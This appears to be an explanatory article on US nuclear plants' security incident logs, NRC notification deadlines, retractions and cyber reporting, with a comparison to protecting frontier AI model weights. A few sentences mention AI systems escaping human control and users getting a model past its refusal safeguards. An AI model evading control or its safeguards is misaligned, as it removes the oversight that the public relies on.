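# Mandatory logs of security incidents and access-control failures in nuclear plants, other high-consequence facilities and frontier AI labs

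## What a security incident log is and how it differs from a report

A security incident log is a running list in which the staff of a dangerous facility record its security failures, including the many that hurt nobody. American nuclear plants must keep one, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them, can read it when they visit. Most entries are routine, such as a guard missing a patrol, lights failing along a stretch of fence, or someone following a colleague through a gate without swiping a badge. Plants report more serious events to the NRC by telephone, usually followed by a written report.

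### A failed door alarm

A vital area of a nuclear plant holds equipment whose failure or destruction could expose the public to radiation. In a hypothetical example, a door into one of these areas has an alarm that should alert the guards when someone opens it. At 2:10 a.m. a guard runs the routine check and no signal reaches the alarm station. The alarm last passed a check at 10 p.m. The guard calls a supervisor, who posts an officer at the door until a technician replaces a switch at 6 a.m. As far as anyone can tell, nobody tried to get in.

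This small event produces several records. The plant keeps a list of everyone who enters a vital area other than the reactor control room, with their name, badge number and times of entry and exit. The alarm station records every alarm, false alarm and alarm check, including the circuit involved and how the guards responded. The technician's repair goes into the maintenance file. *Records*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, requires all of this as a matter of routine, and the plant would keep the same files in a week when nothing broke.

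The failure needs its own entry in the incident log. Under the eCFR's *Recordkeeping of physical security events*, the licensee (the company that holds the plant's licence) must write it within 24 hours of discovering the failure. The entry gives both the time of discovery and the time of the failure itself, which in this case was between 10 p.m. and 2:10 a.m. It names the equipment and the cause, and states whether human error contributed, whether the same thing has happened before and whether an earlier repair failed. It also records the officer at the door and the new switch.

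The plant does not have to telephone the NRC because the supervisor posted an officer at the door within the time that the security plan allows. If the supervisor had missed that deadline, the same dead switch would have required a call within eight hours, according to the eCFR's *Notification of physical security events*. The plant would have had to call within four hours if an intruder had walked through.

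### Four records that people confuse

The times in this table are those of the US nuclear rules.

| Record | What triggers it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic access record | Every passage through a door or opening of a file, innocent or not | At that moment | Nobody outside; it stays on site |
| Incident log | A failure or weakness that someone has recognised | Within 24 hours of discovery | Nobody outside; inspectors can read it on site |
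| Urgent notification | A grave event, or a lesser failure that nobody covered in time | Within 15 minutes to 8 hours | The NRC, by telephone |
| Written follow-up report | Most notifications, unless the licensee has withdrawn them | Within 60 days of the call | The NRC, in writing |

An access record involves no judgement. A card reader stores the badge number it reads, and a file server stores the name of the account that opened a file. These records are voluminous, and nearly all of them show innocent activity. Someone who went through a door without badging in while the alarm was not working would appear in neither the entry list nor the alarm record. An entry is made in an incident log only when a person decides that something was wrong. A site can therefore have flawless access records and an empty incident log, and providing the access records does not answer a request for the log.

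A notification puts speed before accuracy. In the most urgent cases, actual or imminent attacks, the caller gives little more than the name of the site, the type of attack and whether it is still going on. The NRC wants that call within 15 minutes so that it can warn other plants and the Department of Homeland Security, according to its guide to these rules, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2024). If the event later looks less serious, the licensee can formally withdraw the notification, which is called a retraction, and may then have to record the event in the log instead.

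The follow-up report takes longer and gives more detail. Its contents are nearly the same as a log entry's, but the NRC must be able to judge from it whether to take further action, whereas a log entry is mainly for the licensee. The NRC does not expect a formal root-cause investigation for either. The licensee need only make an honest effort to identify the immediate cause and can add to the record later.

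A licensee that has notified the NRC of an event does not have to log it as well. The log can therefore include missed patrols and failed switches but leave out an intruder or a bomb threat, which is recorded in another file. Anyone who counts a plant's security incidents from the log alone may miss the most serious ones. The rule lets licensees use a stand-alone log, their corrective action program (the plant's general system for recording problems and tracking their repair), or both.

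### Why regulators want harmless failures on record

Under older rules, US licensees had to telephone the NRC within 24 hours about certain lesser events. In 1987 the NRC replaced the call with a log entry, also due within 24 hours. The guide issued with the change, the NRC's *Reporting of Safeguards Events*, describes licensees recording events "for quarterly transmittal to the NRC", so the regulator still received the information, but later and in bulk. The present rule does not require licensees to send in the log, so an inspector has to go and look at it.

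The rule's stated purpose for the log is tracking and trending, which is the first of its uses. A security manager can learn almost nothing from one dead switch. If it is the third on the same door in a year, the repairs are not working, the part is wrong for the job, or someone is interfering with it. None of those failures alone would have justified a call to the regulator. To make such patterns visible, each entry has to state whether the failure is recurring and whether earlier corrective actions fell short. Trending also depends on completeness, the share of loggable events that are actually logged. If the night shift logs its faults and the day shift doesn't, the log will show a problem only on the night shift.

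The log also lets inspectors check the licensee's judgement. Many events are in it only because someone at the plant concluded that nobody meant harm. Suppose guards find a prohibited item inside the protected area, the fenced, access-controlled zone around the plant's sensitive parts. The licensee must notify the NRC within four hours if it decides that someone meant harm, but otherwise it records the find in the log. The same rule applies to unauthorised handling of security equipment. Without the log entry, an inspector would not know that the licensee had made this judgement and could not dispute it.

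A third benefit, which the rule does not list among its purposes, is that the log preserves evidence. One of the guide's examples of a loggable event is a worker who got unescorted access to the plant by leaving something damaging out of a background form. If that worker were found next to a sabotaged pump a year later, the entry would show what the plant knew and when. Staff would have written it within a day of discovering the omission, before anyone could know what would follow. The licensee may discard alarm-station records after three years but must keep log entries for at least as long as it holds the licence, so the log may be the only remaining record of an old fault.

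Spotting trends depends on recording faults that look trivial, but writing them up takes staff time and produces a list of a plant's weak points that an attacker would like to have. The NRC has made some concessions to both objections. It exempts holders of small or low-grade quantities of nuclear material from keeping a log because, according to its 2023 rule, the security risk of such material is too low to warrant one. It also lets licensees split an entry, keeping the sensitive details in a restricted file and enough information in the general database to follow the trend. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would revise the security rules, including those on event notifications, partly to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden".

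### The basic terms

A recordable event is one that the facility must write in its log but need not send to the regulator. A notifiable event is one that it must report to an authority within a set time. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent of a notifiable event is the "critical safety incident" that laws in California, New York and Illinois require them to report. The same fault, such as the broken door alarm, can be either kind of event, depending on how the supervisor responds.

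That response was a compensatory measure, which temporarily replaces a failed protection without repairing it. An officer standing at a door can do the alarm's job for a few hours, but this costs money and the officer gets tired. Under the nuclear rules, a plant can log the event instead of reporting it by telephone only if the measure is in place by the deadline in the plant's own security plan, so the plan is important to anyone checking the log.

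An access-control failure is any fault, lapse or weakness that let, or could have let, a person, object or program reach something it was not authorised to reach. The words "could have" are important because in most logged events nobody got in. The definition is also wider than trespass. The NRC does not regard someone who obtained a badge with false background information as an "unauthorized person", because the plant did authorise them, but it recommends logging the case as a weakness in the access system. At a computing company, software will often be what exceeds its authorisation.

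The deadlines run from the time of discovery. The eCFR's *Definitions* defines this as the time when a "cognizant individual" observes, identifies or learns of a security-significant event. That individual is anyone whose position, experience or training should enable them to understand that the event harms security. The guard at the alarm panel would seem to qualify, in which case the 24 hours start at ten past two. But the NRC guide's glossary describes a person whom the licensee has designated, and under the guide this is typically a supervisor or manager. On that reading, the 24 hours start with the supervisor's phone call. The difference is a few minutes in this case but could be days in another. The guide's introduction also counts the 24 hours from the occurrence of the event, while its later pages count them from discovery, as the rule does, and only the rule is binding.

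### Three meanings of "safeguards"

American nuclear rules call the incident log a "safeguards event log". The word "safeguards" is confusing because three groups use it to mean different things.

In US nuclear security, "safeguards" means the protection of plants and nuclear material against theft and sabotage. For example, "Safeguards Information" is the legal label for unclassified but sensitive details, such as security plans, whose release could make an attack significantly more likely. The 2023 rule moved the reporting duties under the heading "physical security events", but the log kept "safeguards" in its name.

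For diplomats and arms controllers, safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to verify that governments themselves are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A broken door alarm matters for these checks only if it bears on whether material has gone missing.

The term "security incident log" avoids the ambiguity of "safeguard", which AI developers use for the limits they put on a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or running filters that block questions about making weapons. In an AI company's records, "safeguard failed" could mean that a user had got the model to give a forbidden answer or that somebody had left the server room open.

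### What a frontier AI lab has to protect

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its most valuable possession is the set of files holding its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or supervision. The lab also guards its training code, which would help a rival or a government build something similar, and its unreleased models, which may be more capable than anything on sale and may not yet have safeguards in place. Stolen nuclear fuel leaves a gap in the inventory, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the access record may be the only sign of a theft.

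Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that frontier AI development is a "security-critical" sector like nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biological research, though this classification is debatable. In such sectors, the worst case is at least thousands of deaths in a short time. For nuclear power, he cites a 1975 NRC report whose upper bound was 3,000 early deaths from a reactor accident, and for biology, an estimate that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions. For AI, he cites expert warnings about help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on power grids and systems that escape human control.

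The evidence for the AI part of the comparison is weaker than for the rest, as Ortega partly concedes. Reactors and laboratories have a history of accidents, but he wrote that the AI systems in public use in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger, and he based his case on how fast their capabilities were growing. He was also writing about harm done by models after their public release, not about break-ins or stolen weights. Extending his argument to these seems reasonable, though, because a model dangerous enough to worry about when its developer runs it is unlikely to be safer when a thief does, and the developer could no longer switch it off.

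## Deciding what US nuclear sites must write down

When something goes wrong at a US nuclear site, the shift supervisor must decide whether to telephone the NRC, write a log entry or do neither. The NRC's 2024 guide advises licensees to check the event against the most urgent notification duty first, then the less urgent ones, and to use the log only if none applies. The logging rule is 10 CFR 73.1210, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The guide explains how NRC staff interpret that rule, and licensees may use another method if they can justify doing so.

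### Who has to keep a log

The duty applies to power reactors (including closed ones), research reactors, spent fuel stores, and hot cells (shielded rooms where staff examine irradiated material). It also applies to sites with larger quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and to companies that ship such material, spent fuel or high-level waste. The current eCFR text includes one more group, under section 73.100, that is not listed in the 2024 guide. The NRC probably added this group on 30 March 2026, when it published a new licensing framework for advanced reactors and amended the log rule.

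The NRC sorts nuclear material into three categories, with the material most useful to a bomb-maker in Category I. Licensees are exempt from the log if they hold only a Category III quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or a Category II or III quantity of lower-grade material. For plutonium, Category III starts at 15 grams. A laboratory with 20 grams would normally have to telephone the NRC about a theft but would not have to record a broken lock on the storeroom. With 10 grams, it would have neither duty under these rules. The exemption also appears to cover factories that make ordinary reactor fuel, however much uranium they hold, because that uranium is low-grade.

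### The 24-hour limit

Staff have 24 hours from the time of discovery to write the entry. To prevent disputes about the time of discovery, the NRC's guide recommends that each licensee's procedures name the people who can determine it. If staff are still looking for the cause at the deadline, they should note this in the entry.

The guide makes an exception for a worker who got unescorted access with false background information. The time of discovery is then when the licensee finishes assessing why the worker gave it. That assessment could easily take longer than a day, so an entry can meet the deadline and still appear weeks after someone first noticed the discrepancy.

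### Failures that staff covered in time

The most detailed part of the rule deals with compensated events, such as the failed door alarm that an officer covered in time. Staff must log such an event if the failure could have let through something that the security system is there to stop. The eCFR lists what it has in mind:

- explosives getting past the barrier that keeps vehicles at a distance;
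- unauthorised people entering a protected area, a vital area or one of the zones that hold nuclear material;
- contraband entering most of those places;
- similar breaches of a shipment.

A weakness can qualify even if nothing has broken. If a guard notices that a storm drain under the fence is wide enough to crawl through, the site has discovered a vulnerability, though the drain may have been there for twenty years.

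Under the present rule, whether a site must log an access-control failure depends on whether the failure "could have" let someone in. The NRC drew the same distinction in 1991 in Generic Letter 91-03, since withdrawn, which gave licensees examples of events they could log instead of reporting within an hour. One example was a card-reader failure that left vital-area doors unlocked. If the same failure left the doors locked with their alarms working, the site did not need to log it, provided that staff controlled access properly.

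The NRC has changed its rules on what counts as an adequate substitute for a failed alarm or lock. Its 1987 guide gave staff ten minutes to put one in place. An observer standing in for a failed alarm had to see the whole affected area, be able to reach the alarm station and have no other duties. A failed lock called for an armed guard. If the observer fell asleep, the site no longer had a substitute and had to report within an hour. Under the 1991 letter, sites could log a sleeping guard instead. They could also log some delays beyond ten minutes, with an explanation, if nobody had meant harm, nothing bad had followed and the site took steps to respond faster next time.

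The current rule has no such allowance. It refers to the time limit in the site's own plan, and a site that misses that limit must notify the NRC. This gives staff a reason to judge their own response times leniently.

### Ammunition

Sites with armed guards must log the loss of more than five live rounds inside a protected area, a vital area or an area holding weapon-usable material. They must also log the discovery there of more than five rounds that are outside the control of authorised staff or that the security plan does not authorise. Training blanks and the ammunition of on-duty police officers are exempt.

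The NRC's guide treats the threshold of five rounds as part of the rule for unauthorised ammunition, but only recommends it as good practice for the site's own ammunition. In either case the threshold applies to each discovery separately. If guards find four stray rounds in January, four in March and four in June, none of the finds requires an entry under the ammunition provision. A careful site would log them anyway, because together they could help show whether somebody was bringing in ammunition a little at a time.

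### Anything else that weakens security

The last provision is a catch-all for any other threatened, attempted or completed act that lowers, or could lower, the effectiveness of security below the level in the site's NRC-approved plan. The guide's examples include failed lighting and an alarm station that has stopped working, although the word "act" suggests that someone did something. The table gives some of the guide's examples.

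| Event | Log entry? |
|---|---|
| A cleared worker follows a colleague through a controlled door, against procedure | Yes |
| One of a site's two alarm stations loses all its functions | Yes |
| Guards miss a patrol, or finish it later than the plan allows | Yes, unless they had planned to skip it |
| A guard leaves an authorised weapon uncontrolled in a protected area | Yes |
| Staff lose control of sensitive security papers, with no sign of theft | Yes |
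| Staff repeatedly fail to obtain or review background information that would have barred someone | Yes |
| A hunter wanders onto the owner's land outside the protected area | No, but the site should consider a suspicious-activity report |

Because the plan sets the standard, the same event can require an entry at one site and not at another. If one plan requires a patrol every two hours and another every four, a three-hour gap is a failure only at the first site. Stricter plans therefore tend to produce longer logs, so comparing the length of two sites' logs is a poor way to judge which site is safer. To check whether a log is missing entries, an inspector also needs the site's plan.

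### What an entry has to contain

The eCFR lists twelve items, which an entry must include where they apply. They fall into five groups.

| Group | Required information |
|---|---|
| Time and conditions | When staff discovered the event; when it happened; weather or other conditions, if relevant |
| The failure | The equipment, structure or procedure affected; a description of what happened |
| Cause | The root cause; whether human error caused or contributed to it, including poor procedures or training |
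| History | Whether earlier events are relevant and earlier repairs fell short; whether this is a recurring failure |
| Response | Any compensatory measures; any corrective actions; when staff took or will complete those actions |

An event can have more than one root cause. If a technician makes a mistake while following a faulty procedure, the entry should give both causes, according to the guide. Recording only the technician's mistake would leave the faulty procedure in place for other technicians.

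The minimum entry in the NRC's 1987 guide was much shorter. It covered the date and time, a line each on the event and the response, the area affected and how staff detected the problem. The present list adds causes and history, which make trends easier to see, but drops the method of detection. This makes the log less useful to anyone checking it, because a site that finds most of its faults by accident probably has others it hasn't found.

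The twelve items also omit other useful facts. The site does not have to record when it wrote the entry, so the required fields alone cannot show whether it met the 24-hour limit. It must describe the compensatory measure but does not have to say when the measure began, although that time determines whether the event belonged in the log. It also does not have to name the person who decided against a notification. The rule sets a minimum, so a licensee can add all of these facts.

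### A model entry

The entry below completes the example of the failed door alarm. All the details are invented. The last three rows go beyond what the rule requires.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discovered | 12 March, 2:10 a.m. |
| Occurred | Between 10:00 p.m. on 11 March, when the alarm last passed a check, and 2:10 a.m. |
| Equipment affected | Magnetic switch on vital-area door 14 |
| Description | Opening the door sent no signal to the alarm station. The lock still worked. The entry list shows nobody using the door after 10:00 p.m. Officers searched the area by 2:55 a.m. and found no intruder and no sign of tampering. |
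| Environmental conditions | Not relevant; indoor door |
| Root causes | (1) A technician left the switch bracket loose during an earlier repair. (2) The repair procedure gives no tightness setting. |
| Human error | Yes: a personnel error and an inadequate procedure |
| Earlier events | The same alarm failed on 20 January. The technician refitted the switch, and that repair did not last. |
| Recurring failure | Yes, the second in two months |
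| Compensatory measure | The supervisor posted an officer with a radio at the door until the alarm passed its tests. |
| Corrective actions | A technician replaced the switch and bracket. Maintenance will add the setting to the procedure and inspect the eleven other doors with this bracket. |
| Completion | Switch and bracket: 12 March, 6:00 a.m. Procedure and inspections: due 26 March. |
| Method of detection | Routine alarm check |
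| Time covered | Officer in place at 2:16 a.m., six minutes after discovery; the plan allows ten |
| Written by | Shift supervisor, 12 March, 7:05 a.m. Decided against notification because the officer arrived in time and nothing suggested malevolent intent. |

An entry that stopped at "switch failed, officer posted, switch replaced" would describe the same night accurately, but it would give nobody a reason to inspect the other eleven doors.

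### A separate log or the general system

A licensee that uses its corrective action program instead of a stand-alone log can record security events in the same system the plant already uses to assign repairs, set due dates and look for patterns. For example, loose brackets on a security door and a pump-room door might involve the same supplier or technician, a link that a security department could miss if it worked from its own log. The licensee must make sure that entries in the program contain enough information for tracking and trending.

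A stand-alone log is easier to inspect and protect, because inspectors don't have to pick security events out of all the plant's other problems and fewer employees need access. Limiting access matters because an entry can reveal weaknesses. In the model entry, door 14 had no working alarm for four hours, and eleven other doors may have the same weakness until the inspections are finished. If such details count as Safeguards Information, only people who need to know them for their work may see them. Classified details also require a security clearance.

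A licensee can get some of the benefits of both the general database and the restricted log by splitting each entry between them. The database might record a recurring switch failure caused by a repair procedure, with an action due on 26 March, while the restricted log records the door number and the guard's response time. The two halves need a shared reference number, and somebody has to check that they agree. Otherwise maintenance staff could close the repair in the database while the restricted log still shows a broken alarm, or an inspector could read one half without learning that the other exists.

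### Why the log never gives the full count

Several kinds of event are exempt from the log besides those that a licensee has notified to the NRC. A suspicious activity, such as a stranger photographing the gates, needs no entry if the licensee has reported it under the separate rule for such activities. Events involving enhanced weapons, which are heavier arms that some licensees have special permission to hold, are also exempt once reported. Under the eCFR, licensees record breaches involving classified information in a different set of records.

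Suppose a site's log for one year has 60 entries. The site also made four notifications, one of which it later withdrew and logged, and filed five suspicious-activity reports. The site had at least 68 events, counting the 60 in the log, the three notifications it did not withdraw and the five reports. Any breaches involving classified information would add to that total.

Adding up the files can also give too high a total. Licensees may log a notified event even though the rule does not require it, so some events may appear twice. The total can also be too low, because the NRC's 1987 guide let a site combine repeated failures with the same cause into one entry, as long as it gave the date, time and duration of each. A site that still does this might record a dozen computer crashes in one entry. To get a reliable total, an inspector has to match the dates and descriptions in all the files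 and decide whether to count failures or entries.

### Records to check the log against

Even a full set of files contains only events that somebody recognised and wrote down. An inspector can look for unlogged events in the routine access, alarm and maintenance records that a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.70, requires many licensees to keep. The left-hand column below comes from the rule's text in the eCFR, and the right-hand column lists what an inspector could look for.

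| Routine record | Possible sign of a missing log entry |
|---|---|
| Entries to and exits from vital areas | Someone left without having entered, perhaps after following a colleague in |
| People authorised for each vital area | A name on the entry list that is not on this one |
| Alarms, false alarms, alarm checks and signs of tampering | A failed check with no matching entry |
| Security patrols and inspections | A missing round |
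| Tests and maintenance of security equipment | An urgent repair to a lock or alarm that no entry explains |
| Visitors and contractors | A visitor on the vital-area list who never signed the register |

A mismatch justifies questions but does not prove that anyone hid something. The badge reader may have failed to record an exit, or the urgent repair may have fixed a fault that could not have let anyone in. Some gaps are lawful, because the entry list need not cover the reactor control room.

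The comparison may also work only for recent events. Licensees must keep the incident log for three years after its last entry or until the licence ends, whichever is later. They must keep the vital-area list for only three years after its last entry, and most of the other records for only three years after making them.

Section 73.70 also covers fewer sites than the log rule, because it omits section 73.100 and the sections that apply to separate spent-fuel stores. Other rules may require similar records at those sites, but an inspector should check which records exist before relying on this method.

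### How the log stopped going to the regulator

Until 2023, the rules for notifications and logs were in section 73.71 and Appendix G. The old appendix divided events much as today's rules do, into those to report and those to record within 24 hours of discovery, according to a copy on the legal website FindLaw. From 1987, licensees sent the agency copies of their logs every quarter, and could submit photocopies or legible handwriting.

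The NRC wanted the copies because a failure that looked minor at one plant might be happening throughout the industry. If ten plants each had one failure of the same model of card reader, none of them would see a pattern, but someone with all ten logs might. The agency argued that it could not decide whether a trend needed action unless it received records of the events.

Generic Letter 91-03 then moved more events from one-hour telephone reports to the log, such as the discovery of a few bullets or an employee's accidental entry into a vital area. The NRC had reviewed the one-hour reports it was receiving and concluded that many did not need to be so prompt, and that its own guidance had caused some of the unnecessary calls. Sites continued to send the agency quarterly copies of the log, so it would still learn of these events, but later.

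A rule from the NRC (1995), *Reduction of Reporting Requirements Imposed on NRC Licensees*, ended the quarterly submissions on 13 April 1995. The agency estimated that the whole rule, which also cut other paperwork, would save each licensee about 20 hours a year. Of the seven comments it received, six came from the nuclear industry and supported the change. The other came from Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, which opposed it. The group accepted that public safety would not suffer but argued that people need access to such reports to take part in regulation. The NRC replied that losing this information would not harm the public interest, and left the wider question of access to a petition the group had already filed.

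The NRC collected copies of the log for more than seven years before it stopped. Its 2024 guide leaves this out, describing the 1987 log as something for inspectors to review on site and the regulations as essentially unchanged since then.

In March 2023 the NRC replaced the old section and appendix with separate rules for notifications, written reports and logs. Its *Generic Letters* index lists the 1991 letter as withdrawn and cites the new rule. Licensees now write fuller log entries than they did in 1987, but the NRC does not routinely receive them.

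Keeping the logs on site saves a nuclear plant little work, since it accounts for only part of the 20 hours saved each year. It also means fewer copies of a list of security weaknesses. But the NRC no longer routinely receives logs from across the industry, so inspectors can compare sites only if they collect the entries themselves or plants share them. The 1995 notice gives no example of a trend that the NRC had found in the quarterly logs, so it is hard to judge how much this loss mattered.

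The quarterly copies also made tampering easier to detect, a benefit the notice does not discuss. If a licensee rewrote an old entry, comparing it with the photocopy in the NRC's files could reveal the change. Today the licensee may hold the only copy. Section 73.70 requires adequate safeguards against tampering with records, but the licensee also operates those safeguards.

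## Reporting a nuclear security event in time: deadlines, exemptions and withdrawals

US nuclear sites have between 15 minutes and eight hours to telephone the NRC about a security event, depending on how serious it is. Section 73.1200 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023) sets the deadlines. The table gives the main triggers for facilities, with examples from the NRC's 2024 guide. Similar deadlines apply to shipments of nuclear material.

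| Deadline | Main triggers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Guards respond to an actual or imminent attack, or officials warn of one within 12 hours | Someone fires at the plant and hits it |
| 1 hour | The site has reason to believe that someone has stolen nuclear material, badly damaged the plant or stopped a reactor by tampering, or has tried or threatened to; officials warn of an attack more than 12 hours away | An uncorroborated bomb threat |
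| 4 hours | An unauthorised person or contraband gets into a protected or vital area, or someone attempts this; a guard's weapon goes missing; staff find a weakness that could defeat the site's defence plan | Forged badges; a strike by the guards |
| 8 hours | A failure could let someone in and staff did not cover it in time; someone tampers with a reactor without interrupting its operation | All the lights around the protected area fail, with no substitute |
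| 60 days after the call | Most of the events above | A written report on causes and repairs |

Until the NRC rewrote the rule in 2023, sites had to report many of the four-hour and eight-hour events by telephone within one hour. The 15-minute deadline applies only to the most sensitive sites, such as power reactors and spent fuel stores, and not to research reactors. The 15 minutes start when guards begin their response or officials deliver the warning. A site may call the local police or organise its defence first, even if this makes its call to the NRC late. The other telephone deadlines start at discovery.

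### One dead alarm, three deadlines

Suppose a guard finds at 06:00 that the alarm on a vital-area door is not working. The site's security plan allows ten minutes to cover it.

| What happened | What the site must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reached the door at 06:08 and nobody had got in | Write a log entry | 06:00 the next day |
| An officer reached the door at 06:25 and nobody had got in | Telephone the NRC | 14:00 the same day |
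| The guard also found at 06:00 that an unauthorised person had got in | Telephone the NRC | 10:00 the same day |

In the second situation, the safer reading is that the deadline was 14:00, because the site discovered the failure at 06:00. The site could argue for 14:10, on the grounds that it had no uncovered failure until the ten minutes ran out at 06:10.

If guards later review the camera recordings and, at 09:00, see a stranger going through the door, the four hours for reporting the intrusion probably run from 09:00, because it is a separate event from the dead alarm. The call is then due by 13:00.

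Sites must also tell the NRC within four hours about security events they have reported to law enforcement, even if no other notification duty applies. If the supervisor covered the door in time but also called the police, the site would probably have to notify the NRC by 10:00 instead of just logging the failure. This rule ensures that the NRC hears about events the police already know of, but it also gives supervisors a small reason not to call the police in doubtful cases.

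### When the clock starts

The time limit for reporting starts when a "cognizant individual" learns of the event. The rule's definition of this person seems to include an ordinary guard, but in its guide the NRC expects a designated supervisor or manager. The NRC gives sites broad flexibility over whom they choose, and accepts that the formal time of discovery may differ from when somebody first identified the problem.

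Suppose the guard who found the dead alarm at 06:00 told no one until 07:30, when he told the supervisor, and no officer had covered the door. The site must call by 14:00 if discovery was at 06:00, or by 15:30 if it was at 07:30. A call at 15:00 would therefore meet the deadline only if discovery was at 07:30.

The NRC could argue that a guard whose job includes checking alarms understands what a failed alarm means, and that the definition in the rule takes precedence over any guide. The site could answer that it had named the supervisor in its procedures, as the guide recommends. The NRC's argument seems stronger, because the site's reading would give more time to sites where staff are slow to report problems. But the NRC would find it awkward to penalise a site for following the NRC's own guide.

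Investigating an event does not extend the deadline for reporting it. The site can take longer to work out what happened, but it must decide by the deadline whether the event is notifiable. If the site is still unsure, the guide advises it to call and withdraw the notification later if necessary. The guide doesn't require sites to assess whether a bomb threat is credible before calling, because they may lack the means to do so in 15 minutes or an hour.

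The guide is more lenient about missing weapons. The rule requires a call within four hours of discovering that an authorised weapon is lost or uncontrolled in a protected area. Under the guide, staff who recover the weapon within those four hours should log the event instead. If a rifle lay in a corridor for three hours after a supervisor learned it was missing, the NRC would then find out only if an inspector read the log.

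### What sites need not report

The rule and the guide exempt several kinds of event from notification. Most exemptions have a sensible purpose, but some depend on the site judging itself.

| Exempt event | Purpose of the exemption | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that staff covered in time | Keeps minor faults off the NRC's emergency line | A late response recorded as a prompt one |
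| An event already notified under a shorter deadline | Avoids repeat calls | Little, though counts by type of event may be too low |
| A response to a threat that the NRC itself passed on | The NRC already knows about the threat | How well the site responded |
| Contraband or tampering without malevolent intent | Separates accidents from attacks | A deliberate act that the site misjudged |
| Entry by someone who got clearance with false information | The site had authorised that person | A successful infiltration |
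| A minor police visit, such as for a traffic accident | Avoids trivial calls | Very little |
| Behaviour that the site judges innocent | Spares the police false alarms | The early stages of an attack |

The exemption for innocent contraband has weak support in the rule's text. According to the eCFR, a site must call within four hours of discovering that contraband has entered a protected area, and the provision does not mention intent. The exemption comes from the guide. The rule on withdrawals partly supports it, since that rule mentions cases where the police find no malevolent intent. But the guide lets the site reach that conclusion itself, using its existing procedures, before anyone outside has heard about the event.

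The last exemption in the table comes from section 73.1215, which covers suspicious activity, such as surveillance, drone flights near the plant or attempts to get staff to talk about its security. A site must assess and report the activity within four hours of discovering it. It must tell the local police first, then the FBI, then the NRC, and finally the local air traffic control tower if an aircraft was involved. The Code of Federal Regulations explains that attackers usually go through predictable stages of preparation, which give the police a chance to stop them.

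Sites need not report anything that seems innocent after this assessment. They can use their knowledge of the area, so a guard who recognises a local birdwatcher doesn't have to call the FBI. But a single site cannot know whether the same van parked outside another plant last week. If three sites each decide that a photographer is harmless, no authority receives the reports that might have helped it connect the visits.

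### Withdrawing a notification

A site can withdraw a notification to the NRC by telephoning again, identifying the earlier report and explaining why it no longer stands. Suppose a guard finds a pistol at noon in a contractor's toolbox inside the protected area, and the site calls the NRC at 15:00. If the police conclude two days later that the contractor had forgotten the pistol was there, the site can withdraw its notification and record the event in its log instead.

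The Code of Federal Regulations allows a site to withdraw a report if the event was invalid, did not require notification or belonged in the log. Its examples are a first report that turned out to be wrong and an event where police found that nobody meant harm. The guide adds cases where the site itself finds that nobody meant harm. The regulations set no deadline for withdrawing a report and do not require the NRC to agree.

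Allowing plants to withdraw a notification is meant to make it easier to report early. A supervisor who could never withdraw one would have a strong reason to wait until the facts were clear, and by then a warning to other plants might come too late. This seems to suit the regulator, which can tolerate some false alarms in return for faster reports.

But withdrawing a notification can also remove most of the paperwork. In the guide's example, a site withdraws its notification on day 35, before sending its written report, and never has to send one. Another site sends its report on day 59 and withdraws the notification on day 85, so it must send a revised report explaining the withdrawal. A site with an embarrassing event therefore has an incentive to withdraw before the report is due.

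By day 35 the recording of the original call may also be gone. The NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023), a guide to reporting computer attacks, states that the agency records calls to its operations centre and keeps the recordings for one month. Without the recordings, anyone reviewing the withdrawal would have to rely on the NRC's notes of the two calls and the site's files.

The log entry should fill this gap, but the rule is unclear about when a withdrawn event must go into the log. The 24-hour deadline for entries will often pass before the site withdraws its notification. The rule also exempts events "for which notifications were made", which a site could read as covering a notification that it later withdrew. That reading is hard to defend, because the rule describes some of these events as recordable. A careful site would make the entry on the day of the withdrawal and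 include the dates of both calls and the name of the person who decided the event was harmless. An inspector could then check that every withdrawal on these grounds has a matching entry.

### Why no plant has used the cyber rule

Section 73.77, which dates from 2015, sets separate deadlines for reporting cyberattacks on power reactors. It covers the computers and networks that support safety, security and emergency response.

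| Deadline | Trigger | Example from the NRC's guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | An attack harmed one of these functions | An attack disrupts the system that detects intruders |
| 4 hours | An attack could have harmed one of them, or someone with access to the systems launched or may have launched an attack | An attack disables the remote control of a vehicle barrier that is already blocking the road |
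| 8 hours | Someone may be gathering intelligence for an attack or planning one | A targeted fraudulent email, followed by a call urging the recipient to open it |
| 24 hours (internal record only) | Staff find a weakness in the cybersecurity programme | Someone connects an unauthorised memory stick, with no sign of malware or misuse |

A licensee must also notify the NRC within four hours of telling another government agency about an event in its cybersecurity programme, if nothing else in the section requires a call.

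In June 2026 the NRC (2026) disclosed that no licensee had ever made a notification under this section. It explained that licensees had instead reported incidents under the general rules for safety events or the rules for physical security events.

Perhaps few attacks met the threshold. A plant's most important systems are on networks that are physically isolated or sit behind a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. If an attack reaches only a less protected network, or the plant's defences stop it before it exploits a critical device, the site does not have to make the four-hour call for attacks that could have caused harm. An ordinary virus on an office computer would therefore not require that call. This could easily explain the lack of one-hour notifications. The explanation is less convincing for the eight-hour notifications, which cover stolen login tokens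 and people asking unusual questions about a plant's defences. It would be surprising if nothing of the kind had happened at any US plant in about ten years.

The NRC's explanation implies that incidents occurred and that the agency heard about at least some of them. The agency is in a good position to know, but it does not give the number of incidents or describe them in its notice. The explanation is also incomplete, because the two channels it names deal mainly with safety problems and with physical events such as intrusions, and neither is an obvious place to report someone probing a plant's cybersecurity. Since the 2023 rewrite, the rule on suspicious activity could have covered some of these cases, but the NRC does not mention it here.

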